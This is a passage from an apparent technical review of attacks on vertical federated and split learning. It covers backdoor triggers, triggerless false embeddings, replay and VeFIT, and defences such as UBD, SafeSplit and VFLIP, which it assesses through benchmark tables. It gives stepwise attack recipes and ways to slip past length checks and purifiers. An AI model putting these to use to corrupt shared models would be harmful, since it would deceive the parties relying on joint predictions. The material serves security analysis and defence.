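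VILLAIN moves each selected coordinate by only 0.4 of the average standard deviation, but the shifts add up. If m selected coordinates vary independently and equally, the trigger moves the embedding by 0.4 · √m standard deviations in the direction of its pattern. This is 1.6 standard deviations for 16 coordinates and 3.2 for all 64 coordinates of the embeddings in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. They found that triggers of at least 16 coordinates kept the success rate high on every dataset.

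Bai and colleagues also varied the trigger's strength from 0.2 to 1. Stronger triggers worked better, especially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and hardly affected main-task accuracy. The firm would therefore have no reason to keep the trigger small if the insurer monitored only accuracy.

To measure how much an embedding stands out, BVBench uses a stealthiness score based on its largest coordinate, ignoring the sign. Let F be the share of the party's training embeddings whose largest coordinate is smaller. The score is

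min(1, 2(1 − F))

An embedding at or below the median scores 1, and one at the 99% quantile scores 0.02. For BackSplitVFL, most clean embeddings scored high and the poisoned ones scored very low, so the active party could tell during training which samples the attacker had changed.

Zhao and colleagues then measured how well the score separated poisoned embeddings from clean ones, using ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a random poisoned embedding looks more abnormal than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. ROC-AUC was close to 1.0 for attacks with a high success rate, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 for those that succeeded less than 20% of the time.

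The active party does not need labels to use the score. Zhao and colleagues compared each embedding with training embeddings of the same true class and, separately, with all training embeddings. The ROC-AUC values from the two comparisons had a correlation of 0.98. The insurer could therefore run the check on new applicants, whose true risk it does not yet know.

The effective attacks in the benchmark produced unusually large numbers, but these results don't show that every effective attack must. They are also weak evidence about a working version of VILLAIN, because VILLAIN barely beat chance on any of BVBench's datasets.

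The check also flags honest applicants, because a limit at the 99% quantile excludes 1% of honest embeddings by definition. If the parties' embeddings vary independently, the insurer would flag about 3% of honest applicants with three parties and about 15% with sixteen. If one applicant in a thousand is an accomplice, a three-party system would flag about 30 honest applicants for each accomplice.

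### Limits that the active party can enforce

*Is the Trigger Essential?* tests a simpler check at inference. Once training has stabilised, the active party records the longest embedding each passive party sends. If a later embedding is longer, the active party treats it as a possible attack and replaces it. The table shows the attack's average success rate in per cent.

| Dataset | Without the check | With the check |
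|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.97 | 0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.06 | 6.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08 | 36.47 |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54 | 62.78 |

The check almost eliminated the attack on the two simple datasets but weakened it much less on the other two. The paper attributes this to complex images being more varied, which makes their embeddings more scattered and some of them very long. In the additive model, if the longest honest embedding is three times the average, the limit c is 3, which lets one attacker among four reach the threshold for changing a decision. Customer records from a real insurer might be as varied as the complex images.

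The published results cover only the attack's success rate. They do not show how often the system decided correctly after replacing an embedding, or how often it replaced an honest party's embedding.

A dishonest party can also influence its own limit, because the active party sets the limit using the embeddings it receives from that party. The wearables firm could send one oversized embedding near the end of training and then use the higher limit for years. A quantile is harder to manipulate, because the firm would have to inflate more than 1% of its embeddings to push the 99% quantile above the size of its largest genuine embedding.

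Normalisation goes further than clipping by giving every embedding the same length, usually by dividing it by its own length. The vectors (0.3, 0.4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so amplification has no effect. But normalisation also lengthens short embeddings. If a short embedding means that the clinic has little information about an applicant, normalisation removes that signal, and the top model may give weak evidence the same weight as strong evidence.

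BVBench tests normalisation on five datasets. The table gives percentages averaged over all nine backdoor attacks and all target classes, first without normalisation and then with it. Both accuracy columns are macro-F1 scores.

| Dataset | Main-task accuracy | Attack success | Chance level | Accuracy on attacked samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 63.73 → 54.70 | 37.33 → 32.90 | 25.00 | 48.16 → 44.86 |
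| KUHAR | 62.81 → 57.53 | 20.48 → 13.58 | 5.56 | 27.20 → 37.15 |
| PTB-XL | 41.86 → 42.56 | 49.48 → 48.15 | 20.00 | 27.80 → 29.94 |
| Vehicle | 83.70 → 84.66 | 73.68 → 73.75 | 33.33 | 35.66 → 42.50 |
| NUS-WIDE | 78.08 → 76.73 | 82.80 → 54.02 | 50.00 | 49.36 → 68.31 |

Normalisation worked well only on NUS-WIDE, where attack success fell almost to chance and main-task accuracy barely changed. On PTB-XL and Vehicle, it hardly affected attack success. On Satellite, it lowered attack success by about four points and main-task accuracy by nine, and it strengthened attacks on the most common class.

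The averages include attacks that put their trigger in the raw data and attacks that barely worked to begin with, so they don't show how well normalisation stops an attacker who relies on large embeddings. The earlier tests by Qiu and colleagues are more informative. In those tests, normalisation helped a lot when the attacker held few features and made little difference when it held more than half.

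### False embeddings of ordinary size

A limit on an embedding's length does not restrict its direction. In the replay attack of Qiu and colleagues, the insurer would receive a low-risk customer's real activity embedding in place of another customer's. It would pass the maximum-length check, and also a limit at the 99% quantile unless the firm chose an unusually long embedding.

Replay works when a party's data contain features that the model associates strongly with one class. Qiu and colleagues give the example of the front end of a red sports car, which marks an image as "automobile". They add that reusing existing features may make the attack hard to detect when the active party checks whether data are authentic.

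A party can also construct an embedding of ordinary size, as HASSLE does by rescaling. The attack in *Is the Trigger Essential?* starts from the centre of a cluster of target-class embeddings. The centre tends to be shorter than the vectors around it because averaging partly cancels their differences. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only 0.71. The attacker can therefore amplify the centre somewhat before its length exceeds even the cluster's average.

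Under the additive model, an attacker who is one of two equally influential parties needs to scale up its embedding by a factor only just above 1. A limit on size therefore offers the least protection in two-party systems, which are the most common kind. With sixteen equal parties, a lone attacker would need a factor of 15, so under a sensible limit it could change only close decisions.

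## Whether the attacker needs a trigger

A party that can send any embedding at inference may not need a backdoor. *Is the Trigger Essential?* argues that a party such as the wearables firm does not need a trigger because it still supplies part of the top model's input at every prediction. The paper also tests an attack without a trigger.

### Honest training, then a false class centre

The firm in this attack follows the protocol throughout training and only keeps records. It also needs one labelled sample from each class, which it might buy or receive when the parties share sample data before training. It then proceeds as follows:

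1. It stores the embeddings that its bottom model produces in the last epoch of training.
2. It runs the labelled samples through its bottom model and uses the results to guide a clustering algorithm, such as k-means, which sorts the stored embeddings into one group per class.
3. It computes the centre e_t of the target class's group.
4. It makes many slightly different copies of an amplified centre:

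   h_adv = η · e_t + δ

   where η is the amplification factor and δ is random noise, drawn afresh for each copy.
5. At inference, it sends one of these copies in place of the true embedding.

In one version, the firm replaces any applicant's embedding. In the other, it replaces embeddings only for applicants in a chosen source class, such as high-risk applicants. It identifies them by checking which class centre each applicant's true embedding most resembles. A firm that wants to help one accomplice can skip this check because it already knows who the accomplice is.

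The clustering was often wrong. With four passive parties, the attacker inferred about 21% of CIFAR-10 labels correctly, when guessing would give 10%. A simple model shows how the centre can still be useful. Let μ_c be the average embedding of class c, and let these averages sum to zero over all C classes. Suppose a fraction p of the target group really belongs to the target class and the rest comes equally from the other classes. The centre of the group is then

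p · μ_t + [(1 − p)/(C − 1)] · Σ_{c ≠ t} μ_c = [p − (1 − p)/(C − 1)] · μ_t

because the other classes' averages sum to −μ_t. With p = 0.21 and ten classes, the factor in front of μ_t is 0.12. The centre points in the right direction but has only 12% of the proper length, and amplification can make up for that. Real errors tend to fall in similar classes, so the direction would be less accurate in practice.

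The same errors do more damage to a trigger. If only 21% of the samples with a trigger belong to the target class, the top model learns a weak association between the trigger and that class, which is unlikely to outweigh the honest parties' inputs.

### The comparison with three backdoors

*Is the Trigger Essential?* compares the attack with VILLAIN, the BadVFL attack of Naseri and colleagues, and BASL, which plants a scaled-up centre of similar embeddings during training. The active party had no features of its own. The first figure in each table cell is the success rate (%) when the attacker was the only passive party. The second is the rate when honest passive parties also took part, with two on Criteo (a dataset of advertising clicks) and three on the other datasets.

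| Dataset | VILLAIN | BadVFL | BASL | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.66 → 1.89 | 94.93 → 2.05 | 70.15 → 1.97 | 100.00 → 93.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.00 → 11.57 | 100.00 → 7.00 | 62.19 → 7.11 | 100.00 → 86.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.35 → 7.85 | 100.00 → 9.19 | 15.84 → 9.14 | 100.00 → 85.08 |
| CINIC-10 | 99.42 → 0.00 | 98.11 → 1.20 | 9.54 → 4.88 | 100.00 → 88.54 |
| Criteo | 99.97 → 99.96 | 100.00 → 99.92 | 100.00 → 99.90 | 100.00 → 100.00 |

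The paper gives four reasons why the backdoors collapsed on the image datasets. Poor label inference put triggers on samples outside the target class. The top model learned the trigger on training samples, which differ from test samples. Backdoor attackers keep their changes small to avoid detection during training. The honest parties' embeddings diluted the attacker's.

Wrong labels cannot fully explain why VILLAIN succeeded less often with honest parties. On CIFAR-10, label inference was about 21% accurate in both settings, but the attack succeeded 99.35% of the time without honest parties and 7.85% with them. It is surprising that VILLAIN worked at all with such inaccurate labels, since a clean-label attack depends on accurate ones. Inference may have been much more accurate for the target class than for the average class.

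The difference between training and test samples does not explain much on CIFAR-10 either, because the trigger had hardly worked in training. The four-party model assigned the target class to only 20.49% of the training samples that VILLAIN had marked. On MNIST the figure was 75.21%, so the rate did fall between training and testing. But some of those marked samples belonged to the target class, and the model would have recognised most of them without a trigger. The paper's claim that a rate above 99% on correctly marked samples confirms the backdoor is unconvincing for the same reason.

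The other two reasons concern magnitude. The triggerless attacker can multiply its embedding by slightly more than the ratio of honest parties to attackers, whereas VILLAIN's trigger stays at a fraction of a standard deviation. A backdoor attacker could also choose a large trigger. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, BackSplitVFL, whose trigger is also in the embedding, succeeded every time among sixteen parties, although the active party could easily have detected it.

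BASL is the most puzzling case, because its planted vector closely resembles the one the triggerless attacker sends. The amount of scaling may explain the gap between 9.14% and 85.08% on CIFAR-10. Poor labels could also have made BASL counterproductive. If most of the samples carrying the vector belonged to other classes, honest training would have trained the top model to ignore it. An attacker who is unsure of the labels may therefore do better not to interfere with training.

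### Problems with the baselines

The backdoor results come from reimplementations, which may not match the original attacks. The label inference rates of all four methods were between 54.49% and 55.17% on MNIST, and similarly close on the other datasets. This suggests that the reimplementations shared one inference method, although the original VILLAIN and BadVFL attacks each have their own. Bai and colleagues reported that 94.03% of the MNIST samples VILLAIN marked were correct. They also reported a 37.32% success rate for VILLAIN on CINIC-10 with sixteen parties, while the reimplementation scored 0.00% on that dataset with four passive parties.

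Such discrepancies are common in this field. Zhao and colleagues found that more than half of the methods they reviewed had no official code, and they contacted the original researchers when their own implementations did not match the published performance.

The near-perfect scores on Criteo may reflect the model more than the attacks. In training, the model correctly classified about 99.8% of the target-class samples, but its overall accuracy on test data was 77.5%. A model that assigned almost everything to the target class would produce these figures if that class made up about 77% of the data. An attack that did nothing would then succeed almost every time. The success rate on unaltered samples would show whether this happened.

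The image results also depend on how the experimenters divided the data. They split each picture by columns, so every party saw part of the same object, and each party's embeddings usually carried some information about the class. A wearables firm whose data are only weakly related to risk would have less of this information to use in an attack.

In the experiments, the attack reached 85% to 94% on four image datasets against three honest parties, which is good evidence that a malicious party can succeed without a trigger. The results provide little evidence that backdoors fail in the same systems.

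### A fairer experiment

He and Chang compare HASSLE with an attacker that trains honestly. This is closer to a fair test, because neither amplifies its embedding. HASSLE did much better, but it also had a correct list of target-class samples and a bottom model trained in advance.

A controlled experiment would use a system whose data divide naturally between the parties. It would fix α, the labelled samples available to the attacker, and the maximum length of an embedding, and then compare four attackers:

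| | Trains honestly | Plants a pattern in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a prepared vector at inference | Class centre | Ordinary backdoor |
| Searches for the best vector at inference | Adversarial features | Backdoor and search combined |

The experimenters would count success only on samples outside the target class and report how often the model assigns that class to unaltered ones. They would run each attack with perfect labels and again with inferred labels, over several random seeds. They would also vary the limit on embedding length, from the length of a typical honest embedding to no limit.

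If the two columns differ only under a tight limit, a trigger mainly helps by making a small embedding more powerful. If the right-hand column does worse with inferred labels, poor poisoning is hurting the attack. The published comparison cannot separate these effects because it varies knowledge, magnitude and training conduct at the same time.

### When a trigger still helps

A trigger gives the attacker a signal that the top model has learned to weigh heavily. Suppose the insurer accepts an applicant when his total score is above zero, and the honest parties contribute −2. The firm's data barely predict risk, so its embedding, a single number in this example, averages 0.05 for low-risk customers and −0.05 for high-risk ones. The model gives this embedding a weight of 1. To change the decision, the firm would have to multiply the low-risk average by more than 40, which is impossible if embeddings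 have a length limit of 1.

Now suppose the firm's embedding has a second number that is normally zero. During training, the firm sets it to 1 for customers it knows to be low-risk, and the model learns to give it a weight of 3. At inference, the firm sets it to 1 for its accomplice. The total rises from about −2 to about 1, and the embedding stays within the same length limit.

In this example, the embeddings carry little class information and their size is limited, and both conditions favour a trigger. *Is the Trigger Essential?* provides evidence that the triggerless attack depends on good embeddings. When the learning rate of the attacker's bottom model was a hundredth of the honest parties' rate, the attack's success rate fell from 93.97% to 2.96% on MNIST and from 85.08% to 2.51% on CIFAR-10. The paper also lists as a limitation the case where a party holds the least significant features.

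A backdoor might not have worked for those parties, because a firm with uninformative data also has trouble inferring labels from its own embeddings. It would need gradients or some other source of label information to plant the trigger.

The attacker may also lose control of its embeddings after training. Suppose an employee of the wearables firm poisons the training and then changes jobs. He can no longer edit what the firm sends, but a backdoor that responds to a pattern in the activity data would still work. It would also work if the insurer later moved the firm's bottom model into a sealed computing environment that reads records directly from the trackers.

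An accomplice could activate such a backdoor through his own tracker. Without a trigger, he would need an activity record that happens to mislead the finished model. Such records may exist, since the dominating inputs that Pang and colleagues found were raw features. But those inputs came from a numerical search, and a person might not be able to produce one by moving about. A deliberately simple trigger is also easy to pass on, so the employee could sell the same instructions to many applicants.

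### Split learning with separate samples

A trigger matters for another reason when each client in split learning has its own samples, as when radiology centres each hold their own patients' scans. To affect other centres' patients, a malicious centre has to change the shared model during training. To cause a particular error without a visible loss of accuracy, it needs a backdoor triggered by something in those patients' scans.

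*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro et al., 2025) studies such attacks in a U-shaped design, which divides the network into three parts. The client runs the first layers (the head), the server runs the middle layers (the backbone), and the client runs the last layers (the tail) and calculates the loss from its own labels. Clients train one after another, and each passes its head and tail to the next.

Unlike the wearables firm, a malicious client in this design holds labels and can change them, and it can alter the loss and the gradients it sends to the server. Its control of the labels lets it run a dirty-label attack without label inference. Every later client starts training from the poisoned model.

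Rieger and colleagues usually simulated ten clients, two of them malicious. Most of their triggers were small coloured rectangles. On CIFAR-10 they also used a semantic trigger, a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The backdoored model classified cars in front of a striped background as birds. A semantic trigger suits an attacker who cannot change other clients' inputs, because an honest client activates the backdoor by submitting such a picture.

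Their defence, SafeSplit, runs on the server. After each client's turn, it examines the last N versions of the backbone, where N is the number of clients:

1. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each client's change to the backbone. This separates broad patterns in the numbers from fine detail, and the server keeps the broad patterns.
2. It adds up the distances from each change to its N/2 + 1 nearest neighbours. A large sum means that the client pulled the model in an unusual way.
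3. It calculates a second score from how far the backbone's parameters rotated during the client's turn.
4. It looks for the most recent version that is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores. The next client continues from that version, using the matching head and tail.

The reasoning is that a backdoor contradicts what the model learned from earlier honest clients, so planting one takes an unusually large change to the model. The table shows the results as percentages, first without SafeSplit and then with it.

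| Dataset and trigger | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 59.3 → 0.0 | 66.6 → 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0 → 0.3 | 66.6 → 66.4 |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2 → 0.0 | 98.7 → 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8 → 3.4 | 83.0 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3 → 0.1 | 76.8 → 76.5 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), rectangle | 30.0 → 0.6 | 58.0 → 63.7 |

Even a clean model sometimes misclassifies a sample as the target class, so the small attack success rates that remain do not necessarily mean the defence failed.

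Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. In one test, the malicious clients knew the server's actual parameters and added a penalty to their loss to keep the rotation score low. SafeSplit still reduced the success rate to 0% at all three penalty strengths, because it also checks the cosine transform.

The defence assumes that malicious clients are a minority, and it discards some honest clients' work. With ten clients, only six versions can pass each check, so at least four of the last ten fail even when every client is honest. Rejected clients stay in the queue and can contribute again later. On CIFAR-10 with the semantic trigger, the defence lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

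SafeSplit would be hard to apply to the insurer's system. The wearables firm and the clinic train at the same time on the same customers, so each update to the top model mixes their contributions, and the insurer has no version of that model that only one of them has changed. A check on training updates also would not stop a firm that trains honestly and cheats at inference.

### What counts as a backdoor

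The names *SafeSplit* and *SecureSplit* can mislead because the methods address different settings. *SafeSplit* concerns clients with separate samples, while *SecureSplit* (Quan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "split learning" for parties that share samples but hold different features, which is vertical learning.

Papers use "backdoor" even less consistently. Zhao and colleagues reserve it for associations planted in training, yet their review includes a version of the hijacking attack that relies only on output probabilities. This matches the version that Qiu and colleagues run without interfering with training. *Is the Trigger Essential?* classifies the dominating inputs of Pang and colleagues as untargeted backdoors, although the attacker chooses a class and the survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues calls them targeted.

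*Is the Trigger Essential?*, whose attacks use no poisoned samples, gives "clean-label" a second meaning. Its clean-label attack replaces embeddings at inference only for samples from a chosen source class, while its dirty-label attack may replace them for samples from any class.

One way to sort the attacks is to imagine retraining the system with the malicious party behaving honestly, then sending the same false inputs at inference. If the inputs work as well as before, the attack uses adversarial features. If they stop working, it is a backdoor attack. If they work less often, it is a hybrid.

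The attack in RVFR's threat model, HASSLE, and the version of hijacking with optional poisoning are probably hybrids by this test, because in each the attacker both interferes with training and searches for a strong false embedding.

An attacker can tamper with training without planting a trigger. In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.55% to 97.96% when the attacker trained its bottom model with 100 times the honest parties' learning rate. In another test, adding a layer to the attacker's bottom model raised the rate from 85.08% to 99.66%. The paper treats both as malicious behaviour in training. A threat model therefore has to state separately whether the attacker tampers with training and whether it plants a trigger.

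The table shows which attacks each kind of access allows. The last three rows apply to split learning with separate samples.

| Can it tamper with training? | What can it change at inference? | Available attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No | Its own embedding | False embeddings, if its data influence the prediction enough |
| No | Only its raw records | False records that still mislead the model after passing through the bottom model |
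| Yes | Its own embedding | A backdoor, false embeddings or a hybrid |
| Yes | Only its raw records, perhaps through an accomplice | A backdoor with a trigger in the raw data, or false records |
| Yes | Nothing in other clients' samples | A backdoor that a feature of those samples activates, or general damage to the model |
| No | Its own samples | False predictions for its own samples only |
| No | Nothing | None |

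## Whether the active party can detect or repair a false embedding

Every defence assumes the wearables firm will cheat in a particular way. Adding noise to gradients helps only if the firm needs gradients for its attack, and searching the trained model for a backdoor helps only if the firm planted one. The table sorts the main defences by when they act and what they are meant to achieve.

| Defence | When it acts | Aim | What it assumes about the attacker |
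|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise and pruning | Training | Prevent label inference | It needs informative gradients |
| Universal Backdoor Defense (UBD) | After training | Find and remove a backdoor | It planted a trigger for one class, in a minority of that class's samples |
| GBD, a general test-time detector | Inference | Detect attacked samples | Its false embeddings differ from clean ones |
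| VFLIP and VFLMonitor | Inference | Detect attacked samples and restore the right answer | Its embeddings conflict with those of the other parties |
| VeFIA | Inference | Verify the computation | Its records were true when the system was set up |

RVFR and CoPur, which repair embeddings on the assumption that most parties are honest, belong with VFLIP and VFLMonitor.

### Making gradients less informative

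The insurer can add random numbers to each gradient before returning it (gradient noise) or set the gradient's small entries to zero (pruning), which turns (0.02, −0.90, 0.01) into (0, −0.90, 0). Both methods are meant to hide the labels, but pruning keeps the largest entries, which may reveal the most.

How well a defense works depends heavily on the attack. *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients during training. On NUS-WIDE, DP-SGD cut the success rate of LRB, a form of gradient replacement, from 95.88% to 2.75%, but main-task accuracy fell from 87.10% to 73.93%. It had no effect on VILLAIN, which still succeeded 99.99% of the time on the same dataset.

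The right amount of noise also differs between datasets, because some produce larger gradients than others. In BVBench, Zhao and colleagues found that gradient noise lowered main-task accuracy by only one point on Vehicle but from 41.86% to 14.24% on the heart recordings of PTB-XL. An insurer that has never seen an attack on its system cannot tell how much noise would stop one.

Neither measure can stop a firm that trains honestly and cheats at inference. The firm needs a bottom model that separates the classes well, but so does the insurer for its own predictions, so noise strong enough to ruin the firm's embeddings would also ruin the joint model.

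### Eight defences against an attacker who trains honestly

*Is the Trigger Essential?* tests its triggerless attack against eight existing defences. Three alter gradients by clipping them, compressing them or adding noise. Marvell adds noise optimised to hide labels, and CAE trains the model on disguised labels. The other three look for backdoors. One monitors embeddings for triggers, ANP prunes suspicious neurons from the top model, and ABL makes the model unlearn samples that look poisoned.

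The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent for the four defences that the paper tested with three honest passive parties.

| Dataset | No defence | Marvell | CAE | ANP | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.97 | 80.30 | 86.04 | 89.81 | 91.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.06 | 81.49 | 78.69 | 86.72 | 84.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08 | 77.51 | 84.54 | 84.45 | 84.13 |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54 | 80.47 | 88.63 | 90.62 | 88.21 |

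Marvell worked best, but it never lowered the attack's success rate by more than 14 points, and most results varied by 7 to 19 points between runs. ANP and ABL had no trigger to find because the attacker had not left one in the model.

The other four defences were tested against an attacker that was the only passive party. The active party had no features, so the attacker supplied the top model's entire input, and there was no honest embedding to compare with the false one. The attack's resilience in that setting is weak evidence of how it would perform against a system like the insurer's. Differential privacy, the noise-based defence, weakened the attack by making the bottom model worse at separating classes, but longer training could make up for that.

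None of the eight defences compares the parties' embeddings at inference. The paper's own maximum-length check runs at inference, but it is applied to each party separately. According to the paper, comparing parties is unlikely to work well because their embeddings differ naturally and dishonest parties may collude. The paper does not test VFLIP or CoPur, so its conclusion that existing defences are largely ineffective does not cover purification.

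### Universal Backdoor Defense

UBD searches for a backdoor after training. Chen and colleagues assume that the active party has kept all the training embeddings and labels and has a small set of clean samples from every class. In their experiments, the clean set was 5% of the training data.

The insurer would run the search once for each class. For "low risk", the steps are:

1. It collects the training customers whom the model rates as low-risk and whose true label is also low-risk. If the firm planted a trigger for this class, the customers carrying it should be in this group.
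2. It sorts their joined embeddings into two clusters with k-means, and treats the smaller cluster as suspect, because attackers usually poison few samples.
3. It estimates the trigger as the difference between two averages:

   δ̂ = (average embedding in the suspect cluster) − (average embedding of the clean low-risk samples)

4. It adds δ̂ to the embeddings of clean medium-risk and high-risk customers and counts how many the model now rates as low-risk.

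The insurer repeats this for every class and names the class with the highest count in step 4 as the backdoor's target. For example, if the suspect cluster averages (4, 1) and the clean samples average (1, 1), δ̂ is (3, 0). If adding (3, 0) makes the model classify 95% of the other customers as low-risk, the model very probably contains a backdoor.

The insurer then retrains only the top model, on the clean samples, to give the right answer with and without δ̂ and to stop linking δ̂ to the target class. A further penalty keeps the averages and variances inside the top model close to those from the original training.

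Chen and colleagues tested UBD with two participants. The table shows the attack success rate before and after the defence, then the share of poisoned samples that UBD put in the suspect cluster and the share of clean samples that it wrongly put there. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | LRB, success | LRB, found / false alarms | VILLAIN, success | VILLAIN, found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
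| CIFAR-10 | 94.10 → 1.71 | 89.33 / 9.48 | 99.82 → 1.35 | 100 / 0 |
| NUS-WIDE | 95.88 → 4.90 | 69.59 / 45.71 | 99.99 → 2.22 | 100 / 0 |
| CINIC-10 | 88.20 → 10.84 | 60.34 / 39.81 | 99.93 → 5.74 | 53.10 / 44.49 |
| ImageNette | 93.85 → 0.00 | 91.01 / 1.56 | 99.98 → 0.00 | 100 / 0 |

Main-task accuracy hardly suffered. The largest loss was on CINIC-10 under VILLAIN, from 75.16% to 71.68%.

In the CINIC-10 row, UBD separated VILLAIN's poisoned samples from clean ones little better than chance, yet the attack's success rate fell by 94 points. Perhaps a rough estimate of the trigger is enough, or perhaps retraining on clean samples caused much of the drop by itself. Retraining the top model on the same samples without any estimated trigger would distinguish between these explanations.

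UBD's assumptions also give an attacker some openings. The rule picks the class with the highest count and sets no minimum, so it picks one even in a system with no backdoor. It picks only one, so a firm that planted triggers for two classes would probably keep one of them. If the firm marked more than half of the low-risk customers, the larger cluster would be the poisoned one and UBD would analyze the wrong group. If a firm trained honestly and attacks only afterward, UBD has no trigger to remove.

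### What clean data means when the attacker supplies it

The insurer can't check whether a sample is clean, because it can't tell whether the firm sent its true embedding. Zhao and colleagues report that all the defences designed for vertical learning depend, openly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings. They argue that a realistic defender has none and doesn't know the number of attackers or target classes, and therefore conclude that none of these defences is practical.

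The objection is strongest for a firm that lies throughout training. A backdoor attacker that poisons 1% of samples leaves 99% clean, so a defence that tolerates a few bad references might still work. The attacker in *Is the Trigger Essential?* trains honestly, which avoids defences that inspect training but leaves the insurer with clean embeddings to use as references for the firm's normal behaviour.

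### Stopping the attack and restoring the answer

Cho and colleagues designed VFLIP in 2024 to detect and repair false embeddings. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input from the visible parts. At inference, VFLIP checks for embeddings that do not fit with the others, discards them and reconstructs replacements. If the firm's embedding looked wrong, the insurer would replace it with an estimate based on its own embedding and the clinic's.

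Cho and colleagues found VFLIP effective against backdoor attacks, but the later benchmark is much less favourable.

BVBench tests eight defences against nine backdoor attacks. The table covers three of BVBench's five realistic datasets and leaves out normalisation. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, attack success and accuracy on attacked samples, in that order, averaged over all attacks and target classes. The accuracies are macro-F1 scores in per cent.

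| Defence | KUHAR | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.81 / 20.48 / 27.20 | 83.70 / 73.68 / 35.66 | 78.08 / 82.80 / 49.36 |
| VFLIP | 0.31 / 6.18 / 0.32 | 22.44 / 33.62 / 21.30 | 41.94 / 50.00 / 41.94 |
| VFLMonitor | 26.17 / 7.11 / 16.18 | 62.52 / 29.03 / 31.79 | 76.74 / 60.11 / 73.24 |
| UBD | 50.58 / 21.50 / 28.45 | 83.13 / 72.05 / 31.56 | 76.86 / 72.46 / 59.03 |
| GBD | 59.98 / 15.23 / 26.01 | 81.10 / 37.61 / 32.06 | 74.02 / 71.76 / 47.85 |
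| Gradient pruning | 58.87 / 20.11 / 27.32 | 84.69 / 67.31 / 39.68 | 78.71 / 79.07 / 53.22 |
| Gradient noise | 40.94 / 15.68 / 22.16 | 82.71 / 57.22 / 53.69 | 75.93 / 54.42 / 71.56 |
| Embedding dropout | 26.96 / 17.17 / 17.92 | 84.57 / 75.41 / 41.99 | 78.65 / 78.42 / 54.84 |

VFLIP has the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested on KUHAR and NUS-WIDE. But on NUS-WIDE its accuracy is 41.94% with or without an attack, and the attack success rate is exactly 50%. A system that gave the same answer for every input would produce these results if about 72% of the samples belonged to that class. Such a system would prevent the attacker from controlling the prediction, but its predictions would be useless.

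Zhao and colleagues compare VFLIP's 21.30% accuracy on attacked Vehicle samples with the undefended system's accuracy of 83.70%. VFLIP's accuracy on ordinary samples was 22.44%, so it did almost as badly without an attack. They also found that VFLIP detected attacked Vehicle samples well, so the weak point may be the reconstruction. Vehicle has only two parties, so VFLIP has to reconstruct one party's embedding from the other's, even though the two parties hold different information.

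GBD is the clearest example of the gap between detection and repair. On Vehicle, it halved attack success and lowered main-task accuracy by less than three points, making it the most usable of the four specialised defences on that dataset. But with GBD, as with the other three, accuracy on attacked samples was lower than with no defence. An insurer using GBD would know that something was wrong with an application but would have to assess it by other means.

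In BVBench, UBD barely changed average attack success on Vehicle, although the paper that introduced UBD reported reductions of 77 to almost 100 points on other data. The two results aren't fully comparable, because BVBench's average includes attacks that rarely succeeded even without UBD. But several attacks on Vehicle succeeded more than 85% of the time, so UBD could still have lowered the average substantially.

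Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence restores correct predictions, which is too strong for NUS-WIDE. On that dataset, VFLMonitor reached 73.24% on attacked samples, compared with 76.74% on ordinary ones, and gradient noise did almost as well. They also say specialised defences clearly outperform generic ones, but a generic defence was best at restoring correct predictions on three of the five datasets: normalisation on KUHAR, embedding dropout on PTB-XL and gradient noise on Vehicle.

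These defences depend heavily on their settings. VFLMonitor uses the k most likely classes for each party, and the choice of k strongly affects how many attacks it catches and how many honest samples it flags. Where a method had no published settings for a dataset, the benchmark reused those for CIFAR-10, which may partly explain VFLIP's collapse. An insurer would also have trouble choosing settings, since it has no labelled attacks to tune its defence on.

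Average attack success can also hide which classes remain vulnerable. On the satellite images, VFLIP reduced attack success to below 10% for three of the four target classes but strengthened attacks on the most common class.

### False embeddings that look normal

A purifier compares the embeddings it receives with the patterns it learned in training, so a false embedding that stays close to normal may survive.

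The false embedding may fit the others perfectly, so that the purifier has nothing to correct. This happened in the earlier example, where the firm sent Anna's activity embedding in place of Ben's.

The change may also be too small to stand out. No autoencoder is exact, so the insurer has to tolerate some reconstruction error. If an applicant's honest score is −0.1 and the insurer accepts anyone above zero, raising the score by 0.2 is enough to get the applicant accepted, and honest embeddings may often differ from their reconstructions by as much as this requires. A stricter limit on reconstruction error would catch the firm but would also flag many honest applicants. This kind of cheating works mainly for applicants near the cutoff.

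Huang tests an attack built to stay close to normal, called VeFIT. The wearables firm trains honestly and infers some labels from the gradients it receives. It trains a stand-in for the insurer's top model on them, then looks for a change to its data and a change to its bottom model that together minimise

λ_1 · ‖ĥ − h‖ − λ_2 · log(1 − p(y | ĥ))

where h is the true embedding, ĥ the false one, and p(y | ĥ) the probability that the stand-in gives to the correct label. The first term keeps the false embedding near the true one, and the second pushes the prediction away from the right answer. The firm computes both changes once and reuses them for every applicant, so the attack is fast enough for a live system.

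In the experiments, the firm trained its stand-in on 10% of the training labels. When it tampered with every inference, accuracy fell as follows.

| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under VeFIT |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
| Credit card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% |
| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% |

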